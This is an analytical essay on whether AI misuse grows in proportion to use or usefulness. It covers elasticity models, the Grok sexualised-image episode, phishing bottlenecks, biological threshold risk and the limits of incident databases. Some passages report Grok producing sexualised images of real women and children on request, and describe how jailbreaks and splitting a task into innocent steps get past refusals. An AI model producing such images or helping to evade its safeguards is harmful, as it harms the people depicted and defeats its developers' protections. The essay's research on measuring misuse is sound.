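# Does AI misuse grow in proportion to usefulness? Evidence from capability releases

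## What it means for misuse to grow in proportion to usefulness

AI models that write text, make images, imitate voices or produce software can be used for harm as well as for ordinary purposes. A model that drafts a good business letter can also draft a good fraudulent one. When developers release a better model and more people use it, harmful use may rise by the same percentage as ordinary use, or by less, or by more. Harmful use may also depend mainly on other factors, such as how easily users can get round the developer's restrictions. Which of these is true affects how cautiously a developer ought to release the next model.

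Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This covers a person who has a chatbot write a blackmail letter. It excludes incompetent use and accidents, such as a chatbot giving a patient the wrong dose. Anderljung and Hazell admit that what counts as harmful depends partly on values, and they keep to cases that most people would recognise as harmful.

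Little misuse is known to have followed the release of GPT-2, a model that continues a passage of text. OpenAI released progressively larger versions during 2019 and studied the risks and benefits between releases, as *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains. When it let anyone download the largest version that November, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no instances of such use. That statement covers only the nine months when smaller versions were available, and OpenAI added that it could not know of every threat. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that harmful uses were possible by training versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

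In late December 2025, users began asking Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images between December 31 and January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. By its conservative estimate, at least 41 percent of the later images, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that also counted images of men and children, put the number of sexualised images at just over three million.

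Grok's image editor was far more capable than GPT-2, but the two releases also differed in many other ways. GPT-2 produced text, and running it took some programming. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) points out that anyone who wanted a fake nude of someone once had to find a tool, obtain photographs, generate the picture in private and distribute it somewhere else. On X, a single public reply did all of this.

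### Capability, use and usefulness

Capability is what a model can do, as measured by tests. When Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text, the medium version scored 6.07 out of 10, the next size up 6.72 and the largest 6.91. Such scores don't measure how many people will use a model. Analysts measure use by counting users, messages, spending or tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes).

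Usefulness is the benefit that people get, and it is harder to observe. One method is to ask people how much money they would accept to go without a product. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026), from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, asks respondents whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for $10, $100 or $200. It found that the average American user wanted $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026. Over the same months, the number of adult users rose from 98 million to 115 million. The paper estimates the total annual benefit as rising from $116 billion to $172 billion.

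The number of users therefore grew by 17 percent while estimated usefulness grew by 48 percent. If misuse had grown by 30 percent in those months, it would have grown faster than the number of users but more slowly than usefulness. The usefulness estimate has limitations. It covers only consumers in one country, and it would include the compensation a scammer would want for giving up a chatbot. Even so, it shows that "in proportion to usefulness" and "in proportion to use" are separate claims. Use is the usual stand-in for usefulness because most of the available data concern use.

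### Count, rate and severity

The number of misuses is a count over some period, and the misuse rate is that count divided by the number of uses in the same period. Severity is the harm that one misuse does. Total harm is the number of misuses multiplied by their average severity, as Anderljung and Hazell also describe it.

Total harm can rise even as the rate of misuse falls. OpenAI's *Introducing our latest image generation model in the API* (2025) reports that ChatGPT's users made more than 700 million images in the first week after the company added the feature. By November 2026 they were making 1.5 billion a week, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with one of the company's product leads. Suppose, for illustration, that two in every thousand images were abusive in the first week and one in every thousand in the later one. The rate would have halved, but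 the number of abusive images per week would have risen from 1.4 million to 1.5 million. If more realistic images also made the average case 50 percent more harmful, total harm would be about 61 percent higher.

A measured rate of misuse depends heavily on the denominator. Fontana and colleagues sampled about two million public Grok conversations from February and March 2026, after X had tightened its rules. They could examine 50,041 in which Grok had made an image, and in 1,526 of these, or 3.05 percent, a user had asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and received one. (In 57 cases the user claimed to be the person shown; without them the figure is 2.94 percent.) The same 1,526 cases make up less than 0.1 percent of all the conversations in the sample. The rate is higher when counted by user, because 839 users, or 4.2 percent of those who had asked for images, were responsible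 for the cases. Among them, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 percent of the cases. Fontana and colleagues warn that a few percent becomes a large number at Grok's scale.

The unit in the numerator matters just as much. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the January episode its own entry, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). That one entry covers around three million images.

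### Elasticity

Economists describe how one quantity responds to another by means of an elasticity, and the idea carries over to misuse. Write

M = k · U^b

where M is the number of misuses in a period, U is the amount of use in the same period, and k is a constant that sets the general level. The exponent b is the elasticity: the percentage change in misuse that goes with a one percent change in use. If k stays the same between two periods, it cancels out when one divides the later period by the earlier, and

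b = log(M₂/M₁) / log(U₂/U₁).

If a service's use grows tenfold, b is the base-10 logarithm of the factor by which misuse has grown, because the base-10 logarithm of 10 is 1. If misuse also grows tenfold, b is 1 and misuse has grown in proportion to use. If misuse grows threefold, b is about 0.48, and if it grows thirtyfold, b is about 1.48.

| Misuse when use grows tenfold | b | Misuse rate afterwards | Extra misuse each time use doubles |
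|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | One tenth of before | None |
| Threefold | 0.48 | 30 percent of before | 39 percent |
| Tenfold | 1 | Same as before | 100 percent |
| Thirtyfold | 1.48 | Three times as high | 178 percent |

For any b between 0 and 1, the rate falls while the count rises. People can therefore disagree about whether things are getting better in the threefold case, because each use has become safer but there are three times as many victims.

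Total harm also depends on how severe each misuse is. If the number of misuses grows with use, U, as U^b, and the average harm per misuse grows as U^c, then total harm grows as U^(b+c). For example, if use grows tenfold and misuse only threefold, total harm would still grow in proportion to use if the average misuse became about 3.3 times as harmful.

The answer also depends on whether misuse is compared with use or with usefulness. If misuse grew exactly in line with the number of users, its elasticity would be 1 with respect to users but, on the figures of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, only about 0.4 with respect to consumer benefit. A claim that misuse is "less than proportional" therefore needs to specify whether it means proportional to users or to benefit.

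### Why a slope is not a cause

Calculating b from two dates assumes that k is the same at both. The constant k covers everything other than the amount of use that affects the count, including the developer's safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account bans), offenders' motives and the effort that goes into finding them. If any of these changes between the two dates, its effect is wrongly included in b. Suppose that misuse is truly proportional to use (b = 1), that use grows tenfold, and that the developer meanwhile installs a filter that stops half of all misuse. Misuse then grows fivefold, and the calculated b is 0.70. If the developer had instead doubled the share of misuse it detects, the count would have grown twentyfold, and the calculated b would have been 1.30. The second error is an example of detection bias, a change in counted misuse that comes from looking harder.

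The Grok episode is even harder to interpret. Images rose about fourteenfold between the two nine-day spans, but Conger and colleagues give no figure for sexualised images in the first span. If all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, b would be about 0.66; if 41 percent had been, it would be 1, and if 5 percent, about 1.8. Knowing the share would not settle the matter, because much of the new use was itself abuse, and misuse was driving use at least as much as the reverse. Interest took off when Musk posted a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, which sent people to the image editor, many of them specifically to undress someone.

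Road safety research has faced the same problem for much longer. Injury risk per cyclist is lower where more people cycle, as in the Netherlands and Denmark, and higher where few do, as in Britain and the United States. Injuries therefore rise less than in proportion to cycling, which means their elasticity is below 1. *Contextualising Safety in Numbers* traces the idea back to Reuben Smeed's work on cars and road deaths. The pattern is consistent across studies, but *A Transport Policy Whose Injury Impacts May Go Unnoticed* cautions that researchers understand the mechanism too poorly to call the pattern causal. Drivers may take more care where cyclists are common, but safe roads may also persuade people to cycle. The record for AI is far shorter. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI systems, tries to build an equivalent of deaths per vehicle mile from incident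 and usage data, but has only three yearly data points. It describes the result as descriptive and says it does not show the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed.

One better test follows the same model through a change in its rules, so that fewer other things vary. On January 8, 2026, X restricted Grok's image-making to paying users, and the following week it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) found people in minimal attire in around half of a sample of Grok's images from the turn of the year, and in fewer than 10 percent by January 13–14. A loss of capability is very unlikely to explain so large a drop within two weeks, especially since Grok's own app and website kept producing more explicit pictures than X allowed. It is less certain how much of the drop came from the restrictions, because public outrage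 was growing at the same time and the paywall changed who was making requests.

The other design compares similar models under different rules. Reuters reporters gave Grok a batch of 43 prompts and got sexualised images from 29 of them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama declined identical or nearly identical prompts every time. This design isolates the effect of safeguards well, but it doesn't measure how many people make such requests. The test also needs repeating, because Grok had complied more often in an earlier batch and, according to The Independent, Reuters could not tell whether the model, the policy or chance explained the difference.

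### Sources of evidence and forms of access

Evidence on misuse comes in several forms. Incident databases collect cases of harm, mostly from the press. Abuse reports count the complaints, banned accounts and illegal images that companies and hotlines record. Threat-intelligence reports describe malicious operations that companies found and stopped. Experiments can measure uplift, meaning how much more an offender achieves with AI than without it. Release histories show what happened after a new ability reached the public.

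How much control a company has over the use of its model depends on how people reach it. Many models run on a company's own computers, and users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface. The company can log the requests, filter them and ban accounts. It can also limit a particular ability to vetted users or approved purposes, which is called capability gating. Anderljung and Hazell suggest this for drug-discovery models, which could withhold highly toxic compounds from everyone except approved researchers working on countermeasures. Such restrictions usually block some legitimate use as well, which Anderljung and Hazell call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff.

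Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can then remove the safeguards, which in early versions of the image model Stable Diffusion meant deleting a few lines of code. Anderljung and Hazell stress in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that the developer also cannot take the model back. Such a release ends the adaptation buffer, the time others have to prepare defences between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. Staged release, which gives access to more people or more functions one step at a time, can lengthen that buffer only while the developer still controls the next step.

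Openness alone does not predict abuse, since GPT-2 was downloadable and Grok's image editor on X was a company's service. But it determines what anyone can measure. When a model runs on users' own machines, no company has a log of their requests, so both M and U have to be estimated from other sources, such as download counts, forum posts and victims' reports.

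## Four views of how misuse and usefulness are related

Researchers and AI companies explain the link between misuse and usefulness in four main ways. On the proportional view, misuse grows in proportion to use. On the bottleneck view, it grows more slowly than use, because offenders also need money, accounts, materials and nerve, which AI does not supply. On the threshold view, total harm grows faster than use once a model enables a crime that almost nobody could commit before. On the safeguards view, misuse depends mostly on who can access a model and what the model refuses to do.

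In the formula M = k · U^b, b is 1 under the proportional view and below 1 under the bottleneck view. The safeguards view concerns k. The threshold view mainly concerns severity, which the formula leaves out. Many writers hold more than one of these views, often for different crimes.

### The proportional view

Few writers, if any, defend strict proportionality. Anderljung and Hazell expect people to increasingly use AI for harm as systems grow more capable, but this claim is only about direction and would hold whether the elasticity were 0.2 or 2.

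Proportionality is still worth taking seriously as a default because it has important implications. Anderljung and Hazell propose weighing a model's harms against its benefits with a Value Ratio. This is the number of misuses divided by the number of uses, multiplied by the average harm of a misuse divided by the average benefit of a use. Suppose one use in a thousand is a misuse, and a misuse does 500 times as much harm as an ordinary use does good. The ratio is then about 0.5, so the benefits are about twice the harms. If misuse grew exactly in proportion to use and severity stayed the same, the ratio would stay at 0.5 however popular the model became. A developer who had already accepted that ratio would have no new reason to reject it. Anderljung and Hazell don't claim that the ratio is constant.

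One assumption behind the case for proportionality is that the same skills serve good and bad ends, so a model can't improve at useful work without also improving at harmful work. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) gives the example of reasoning over biological data and guiding laboratory experiments, which could speed up drug discovery but also help someone recreate a known pathogen. *Safetywashing* (2024) provides some supporting measurements. It compared models' general capability with their scores on a test of knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and found a strong link in all three fields.

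The link is weaker for practical knowledge. *FUSE* (2026), which tests models on several thousand biology and chemistry questions, concludes that general scientific proficiency overstates how much a model knows about carrying out something dangerous. Claude 3 Haiku, an older, smaller Anthropic model, scored 16.8 percentage points lower on a subset of questions about enabling knowledge than on the full set, and Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, scored 14.8 points lower. Greater knowledge in a model also does not by itself lead to more cases of misuse.

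Proportional growth also requires offenders to be a steady share of users. The number of misuses is the number of users, times the share who are offenders, times the misuses per offender. If the number of users doubles and the other two terms stay the same, misuse doubles. A steady share is plausible for a mature product whose new users resemble its old ones, but less so in the early years. Offenders may adopt a tool early because they stand to gain more from it, and the general public may then lower their share. The opposite happened with Grok in January 2026, when the chance to abuse the image editor drew in many of the new users. Where a few repeat offenders cause much of the abuse, as they did on Grok, a change in their behavior can also change the total even if overall use stays the same.

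If the proportional view is right, the misuse rate should stay flat across several releases as long as safeguards and detection do not change. A steady rise or fall would count against it. So would a rate that jumped when a company added photo editing but stayed flat when it added an equally popular feature for summarising documents.

### The bottleneck view

A phishing operation, which tricks people into giving up passwords or money, needs more than a well-written email. Someone has to register web addresses for the fake sites, get messages past spam filters and move the stolen money. If any of these steps limits the operation, better writing makes little difference.

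Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, looked for a surge in phishing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails was probably not what limited phishing. They also cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. If Herley is right, fluent text may be no advantage. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that offenders may have been slow to adopt the new tools. The phishing figures also predate the far more capable models of 2025 and 2026.

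If writing messages takes up a fifth of a fraudster's working time, a model that does all the writing instantly lets him handle 25 percent more victims, and better prose will not raise that figure. If AI takes over tasks that fill 80 percent of his time, he can handle five times as many victims as before. The bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for models that only write text, and it weakens as AI agents, which can operate software and carry out long tasks unaided, take on more of the work.

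*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) provides the best evidence on what holds offenders back. It draws on a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, and finds that AI coding tools mostly helped people who could already program. Novices got more out of ready-made attack scripts than out of the AI tools. Forum members had been sharing those scripts for years, so a lack of programming skill had not been stopping many novices. Running a criminal business depends more on administration, dealing with customers and cashing out than on programming. Newcomers also learn from other members and value belonging to the group, which a chatbot does not replace.

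Hughes and colleagues also describe saturated markets. People who earn advertising money from spam websites complained of falling revenue, partly because Google's AI summaries kept readers from clicking through. They responded by using AI to publish more. Some romance scammers reported losing victims to chatbots. In such markets, attempts can rise quickly while earnings stay flat, so a count of AI-written spam would be a misleading measure of the harm.

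After January 2026, large numbers of forum members began using Claude, Anthropic's model, mainly for the ordinary programming that any business needs. Many who finished a project then complained that they couldn't make money from it. However, Hughes and colleagues studied small operators. Organised crime groups and government hackers have more staff and money, and may well make better use of the same tools.

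The second part of the bottleneck view is that defenders use AI too. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes this case. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy slowly because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. They don't expect misuse to lag for the same reason. Their follow-up from the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), points out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse rests on the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more.

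Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of odd inputs to other software until it breaks. Anyone can download a fuzzer, and for years fuzzers have found flaws at a scale no human could match. They became mainly a defensive tool because the people who maintain a system can test it more thoroughly than an outsider can, and can fix what they find. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the change was painful, recalling a period when fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the present transition.

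It is unclear whether defenders will have the advantage this time. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reviewed the literature and found nine arguments for an attacker's advantage and nine for a defender's. Better defences reduce the harm from misuse but may not reduce the number of attempts, whereas a scarcity of money, accounts and materials does. For example, a phishing email that a filter blocks is still a misuse.

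If the bottleneck view is right, crime should respond to changes in the supply of whatever is scarce, as phishing did when Freenom closed, and only weakly to new models. A surge in completed crimes after a release would count against the view if the other inputs had not become cheaper, especially if many of the offenders were newcomers. Another sign to watch for, according to Hughes and colleagues, is forum members selling AI services for running botnets (networks of hijacked computers), or at least sharing guides. They expected to see this by now but found almost none of it.

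### Marginal risk

A count of AI misuse can include crimes that offenders would have committed without AI. Suppose a gang writes 1,000 fraudulent emails by hand one year and sends another 1,000 the next, 600 of them written by AI. AI misuse has risen from zero to 600 cases, but if the emails are no more convincing than before, AI has not added to the victims' losses.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the extra harm *marginal risk*. They define it as the additional risk society faces because of open models, compared with existing technologies, closed models or some other reference point. The same idea applies to any release. To estimate marginal risk, they propose first describing the threat and who is behind it, then the existing risk and defences, and then the evidence that the model adds to the risk. They also recommend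 considering how easily new defences could be added and stating the remaining uncertainties.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues applied this checklist to seven earlier analyses of misuse. The analyses of phishing, hacking, disinformation and biological weapons offered no evidence of marginal risk. Those of voice-cloning scams, sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material offered at least some. They stress that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong, but the split may reflect what people could already do without AI and what defenses already existed. People could already write a fraudulent email or find a software flaw without a language model, and defenders already had filters and scanners. Making a convincing sexual image of a particular classmate used to take skill and time, and there were few barriers to sharing one.

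The choice of baseline can determine the answer in advance. A new open-weight model may add a great deal to what an offender can do with an internet search, but almost nothing to what they can do with last month's open-weight model. A series of releases can therefore add a large risk in total even if each release adds only a small risk over the one before.

Marginal risk also shows that the proportional and bottleneck views can both be right about the same crime. Fraudsters may adopt AI at the same pace as everyone else, so AI misuse rises in proportion to use, while total fraud barely changes.

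### The threshold view

*The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, makes the strongest case that harm could outpace use. Amodei observes that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and that few people have both. He thinks the two may even be negatively correlated, since somebody able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose, while a disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the discipline and training. He fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner a virologist's abilities.

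An example with invented numbers shows how powerful this mechanism could be. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 100 want to cause a pandemic and 1,000 know how. If motive and knowledge are unrelated, the expected number of people with both is 0.001, or less if they are negatively correlated. If AI then puts the knowledge within reach of one adult in a hundred, the expected number rises to one, a thousandfold increase, even though the number of AI users may hardly have changed.

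Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a similar danger, in which AI gives its users weapons expertise and a large workforce and upsets defences that took years to develop. OpenAI's safety policy rates a model's biological capability as High if the model could meaningfully help novices with basic relevant training create a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI says it will not release a model above this threshold until it is confident that its safeguards are sufficient.

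The evidence on how close models are to such a threshold has changed over time. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model gave no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. Amodei writes that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. Doubling a very small chance leaves it very small, so this alone would not cross a threshold. But Amodei believed that models without safeguards were approaching the point where they could guide someone with a science degree in another field through the whole process.

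The obvious reply, on the bottleneck view, is that an attack requires materials, equipment and know-how that people pick up only by practice. Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to tighten control over those steps. OpenAI agrees that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, though not an absolute one. Amodei doubts that the barrier is currently very high, citing an MIT study in which 36 of 38 companies that make custom DNA fulfilled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. He supports mandatory screening of DNA orders but sees it as a complement to safeguards on models. In the 2025 journal version of their paper, Anderljung and Hazell, with co-author Moritz von Knebel, also include DNA screening among the restrictions outside AI that the new risks call for.

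Amodei himself raises what he considers a better objection, that bad actors may not do what has become possible. A biological attack could infect the attacker, might take months of patient work, and doesn't fit the military fantasies of many violent people. Amodei thinks an attack probably won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible. But he calls this flimsy protection, because motives change and committed terrorists have been patient before. Over a few years and across millions of people, he sees a serious risk of a major attack.

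This makes the threshold view hard to refute in biology. If the chance of an attack were 5 percent a year, there would still be a 77 percent chance of five years without one. Experiments can provide more evidence than waiting. If novices with an unrestricted model kept failing at the difficult laboratory steps, even with months to practise on harmless substitutes, the mechanism would be much less plausible.

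Hacking allows a faster test of the threshold view, since attacks are frequent and models have already crossed some thresholds. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes Anthropic's April 7, 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos, a model that had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human guidance. If the threshold view is right, the worst cyberattacks should become much more damaging as such abilities spread, or people without training should begin to carry out attacks that used to require a skilled team. If neither happens once comparable models are freely available, the view will look much weaker for hacking. Amodei is less worried about hacking than about biology. He thinks hacking rarely kills people and that defenders have at least some hope of keeping up.

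*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) tries to quantify the mechanism, with more mixed results. It models nine attack scenarios and splits the risk in each into the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per attack. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine. All four factors contributed to the increase, and neither the weakest nor the strongest attackers consistently gained the most. That fits a general rise in the number and severity of attacks better than a sudden leap in what amateurs can do. The results are estimates rather than observations, and the paper advises against basing decisions on the exact figures.

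The journalist Derek Thompson, whose *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) prompted Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because some of its dangerous abilities emerge without its developers foreseeing them. If he is right, a developer may not learn which threshold a model has crossed until people are already using it.

### The safeguards view

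The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran fraud tasks on 14 text models. Its paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* concludes that "safety alignment, not capability level, determines misuse risk." Safety alignment here means the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

Suppose users send a model 10,000 harmful requests and its safeguards stop 99 percent, so 100 get through. If the next model has equally effective safeguards but attracts twice as many harmful requests, 200 get through. If somebody removes the safeguards from the original model, all 10,000 do. Changes in safeguards can therefore affect misuse far more than changes in capability or popularity. Once the safeguards are gone, capability starts to matter a great deal, because it determines how much help each offender receives.

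*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) plotted models' hazardous biological knowledge against how often they refused harmful questions. The points were scattered, which suggests that the two may be independent. If so, developers can't count on models becoming safer as they become more capable, but more knowledgeable models won't necessarily answer more harmful questions either.

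Imperfect safeguards can still have an effect. Hughes and colleagues, who are sceptical of most claims about AI and crime, found "some clear positive effects" even from guardrails that people could get round fairly easily. After 2024, forum members complained about how hard it was to find jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its refusals) that worked for more than a week. In 2023, one seller offered fake nudes of any woman for a dollar each, or $40 for 50. Customers pay for such pictures only if they can't easily make them themselves. Hughes and colleagues contrast this small trade with the mass abuse on Grok, and suggest tracking the prices of these services to measure how well guardrails work.

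Narayanan and Kapoor put less trust in model safeguards. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests makes misuse harder for casual offenders, but they consider it inherently brittle, because whether a request is harmful often depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing attack may involve scanning social media profiles, picking out employees who have shared personal details and writing each one a persuasive message. Marketing departments do much the same, and an attacker can request each step separately and combine the steps in code. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather rely on email filters, browser protections and staff training, which work whether a person or a model wrote the message.

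The phishing example is strong, but it doesn't apply to every crime. The harmful intent is obvious when someone asks a model to undress the woman in a photograph or explain how to make a pathogen spread more easily. Refusals would probably work well against abuses like these and poorly against fraud, where most requests look innocent, so both sides may be partly right.

Even good safeguards may be inadequate against the most serious crimes. In *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke told Axios that detecting 99 percent of dangerous biological requests would not be enough and that the company basically needed "near perfection". At that detection rate, 100 of every 10,000 dangerous requests would succeed, which is tolerable if each produces a clumsy scam email but not if each brings somebody closer to causing a pandemic. Safeguards also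 cost money. Amodei writes that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models, and he worries that competitors will skip such filters to save money.

If the safeguards view is right, abuse should rise or fall within days when a company changes its rules but not its model, and among equally capable models it should be concentrated on the least protected. It would count against this view if more capable models attracted more successful misuse than less capable ones with equally strong safeguards, or if blocked offenders moved to another model and did as much harm there. In the second case, a company's safeguards would lower its own misuse figures without helping victims.

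### Where the views are compatible

The bottleneck and threshold views appear to conflict most sharply, but much of the conflict disappears once one separates the number of cases from their severity. Suppose that use grows tenfold and ordinary misuse only threefold, from 1,000 cases to 3,000, each doing one unit of harm. AI also makes possible a single attack of a new kind, which does 10,000 units. The count rises to 3,001, an elasticity of about 0.48, which fits the bottleneck view. Total harm rises from 1,000 units to 13,000, an elasticity of about 1.11, which fits the threshold view. Until the attack, both had grown more slowly than use.

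Amodei agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan on more of the facts than their reputations suggest. He expects ordinary obstacles to stop most people who might want to commit a biological attack, and they expect a rough period in which attackers sometimes have the advantage. Both sides want better screening of DNA orders. They differ mainly over how much to rely on such controls. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that restricting models gains a few months at most and encourages governments to keep expanding their powers. Amodei thinks a biological attack would spread faster than any defence could respond, so prevention has to come first.

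The safeguards view can be combined with any of the other three. If safeguards stay equally effective, misuse may still grow in proportion to use, or it may grow more slowly because money and materials are scarce. A threshold crime may stay out of reach as long as the safeguards work, which is roughly how Anthropic and OpenAI justify releasing models whose unrestricted versions worry them. The proportional and bottleneck views can't both be true for the same count in the same field, because the first puts b at 1 and the second puts it well below 1. But the proportional view could be right for image abuse, where the picture is most of the crime, while the bottleneck view is right for fraud.

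### What evidence can decide

The most direct question, and in principle the easiest to answer, is whether misuse counts grow in proportion to use. Answering it requires figures for both from the same service over several years, during which the company puts the same effort into finding offenders. If the misuse rate falls steadily under those conditions, the proportional view is wrong for that service.

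The views also differ on which abilities lead to more misuse. If offenders are a steady share of users, any improvement that draws more users should increase misuse in proportion. If scarce inputs or thresholds matter more, misuse should rise mainly when a model gains an ability that removes a difficult step, such as altering a photograph of a real person, and change little when the model gets better at everyday work.

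Researchers can test what limits offenders with something close to an experiment. Authorities sometimes close a service that criminals depend on, and companies sometimes release a model that does one of the criminals' jobs. Comparing how the number of completed crimes changes after each kind of event would show which input was scarce. For crimes too rare to count, researchers can find the scarce input through trials in which novices attempt a harmless version of the dangerous task.

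Measuring severity requires data on losses or victims per case, including the rare, most severe cases, which an average can hide. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that AI incidents are becoming more severe, but it attributes this to capabilities outpacing reliability, which suggests accidents at least as much as misuse.

The best test of whether safeguards break the link between capability and misuse is a change in one model's rules, as with Grok in January 2026. A drop in abuse on one service supports the safeguards view only if the abuse does not move elsewhere, and abuse that moves to open-weight models is hard to count.

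## What the counts of AI misuse include and miss

Every published count of AI misuse covers only the cases someone noticed and recorded. Journalists, victims, hotlines and companies notice different cases, so each source has its own detection bias, and the share of cases it records, p, changes for different reasons.

### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects news reports of harm involving AI. Anyone can submit a report, and editors check submissions and merge reports of the same event into one incident. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 in 2024. The yearly total stayed below 100 until 2022.

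These totals mix misuse with accidents, such as robotaxi crashes and court filings that cite non-existent cases. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews sorted 346 entries for 2025 by type. It found deepfakes (fake audio, video or images) in 179 entries, or 52 percent, and fraud in 132, of which 107 also used deepfakes. In total, 204 entries, or 59 percent, involved a deepfake, fraud or both. That is a fair rough estimate of the share that was deliberate misuse, though it omits hacking that involved neither and includes deepfakes made without harmful intent. A tracker at MIT, which uses a language model to classify every entry, shows the intentional share rising each year from 2021 to 2025. Stanford's total is higher than Cybernews's, probably because editors keep adding incidents to past years.

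The AI Incident Database has grown faster in 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incidents that editors added from May to July, up from 108 in the winter edition, which covers the three months to January. By mid-November the newest entry on the database's front page was number 1828, which is 210 higher than at the end of July. New entries had therefore risen from 36 a month in the winter to about 60 a month since July.

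Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, warns against reading such batches as measures of how often harm occurs. Some of the new entries concern events from years earlier. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election prompted Atherton to search the local press and work backwards. As a result, Kosovo, with fewer than two million people, accounted for 14 of the batch's 25 entries on political influence. The search found cases that the international press had missed, but it also raised p for one country in one quarter.

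p is usually very low. Journalists prefer surprising or controversial events, and *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that people submit only a tiny fraction of published stories, nearly all of them in English. Often a single prolific submitter supplies most of the reports on an incident. One such submitter described stopping when new articles added nothing new or when time ran out. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the database has a tight budget and relies on manual annotation, so a surge in harm could exceed what its editors can process.

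*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that more than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. A victim may know that a fake video appeared on Facebook but not which model produced it. Without knowing the model, researchers cannot divide the number of such cases by how much that model is used.

The OECD's incident monitor collects news automatically in many languages, so its count isn't limited by how many reports editors can process. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded for all of 2025. But this broad collection also produces duplicates. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, and found eight entries for 2024 and 77 for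 2025. After they removed duplicates and general stories about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. This reduced the apparent rise from nearly tenfold to threefold, and the remaining cases are too few to support either figure.

A single entry can also cover thousands of harms. In the AI Incident Database, the same search produced 12 matches for 2025, which Mengesha and colleagues estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Two entries about whole platforms accounted for almost all of that total. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) sensibly uses the database only to confirm that particular cases happened, not to estimate how many there were.

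### Press attention and fatigue

Press attention can make misuse appear to grow with AI use when it does not. Suppose AI use triples while actual misuse stays at 10,000 cases a year. The press now covers AI more, so the share of cases that reach a database rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. Recorded incidents rise from 100 to 300, and the calculated elasticity is 1 although the true value is 0.

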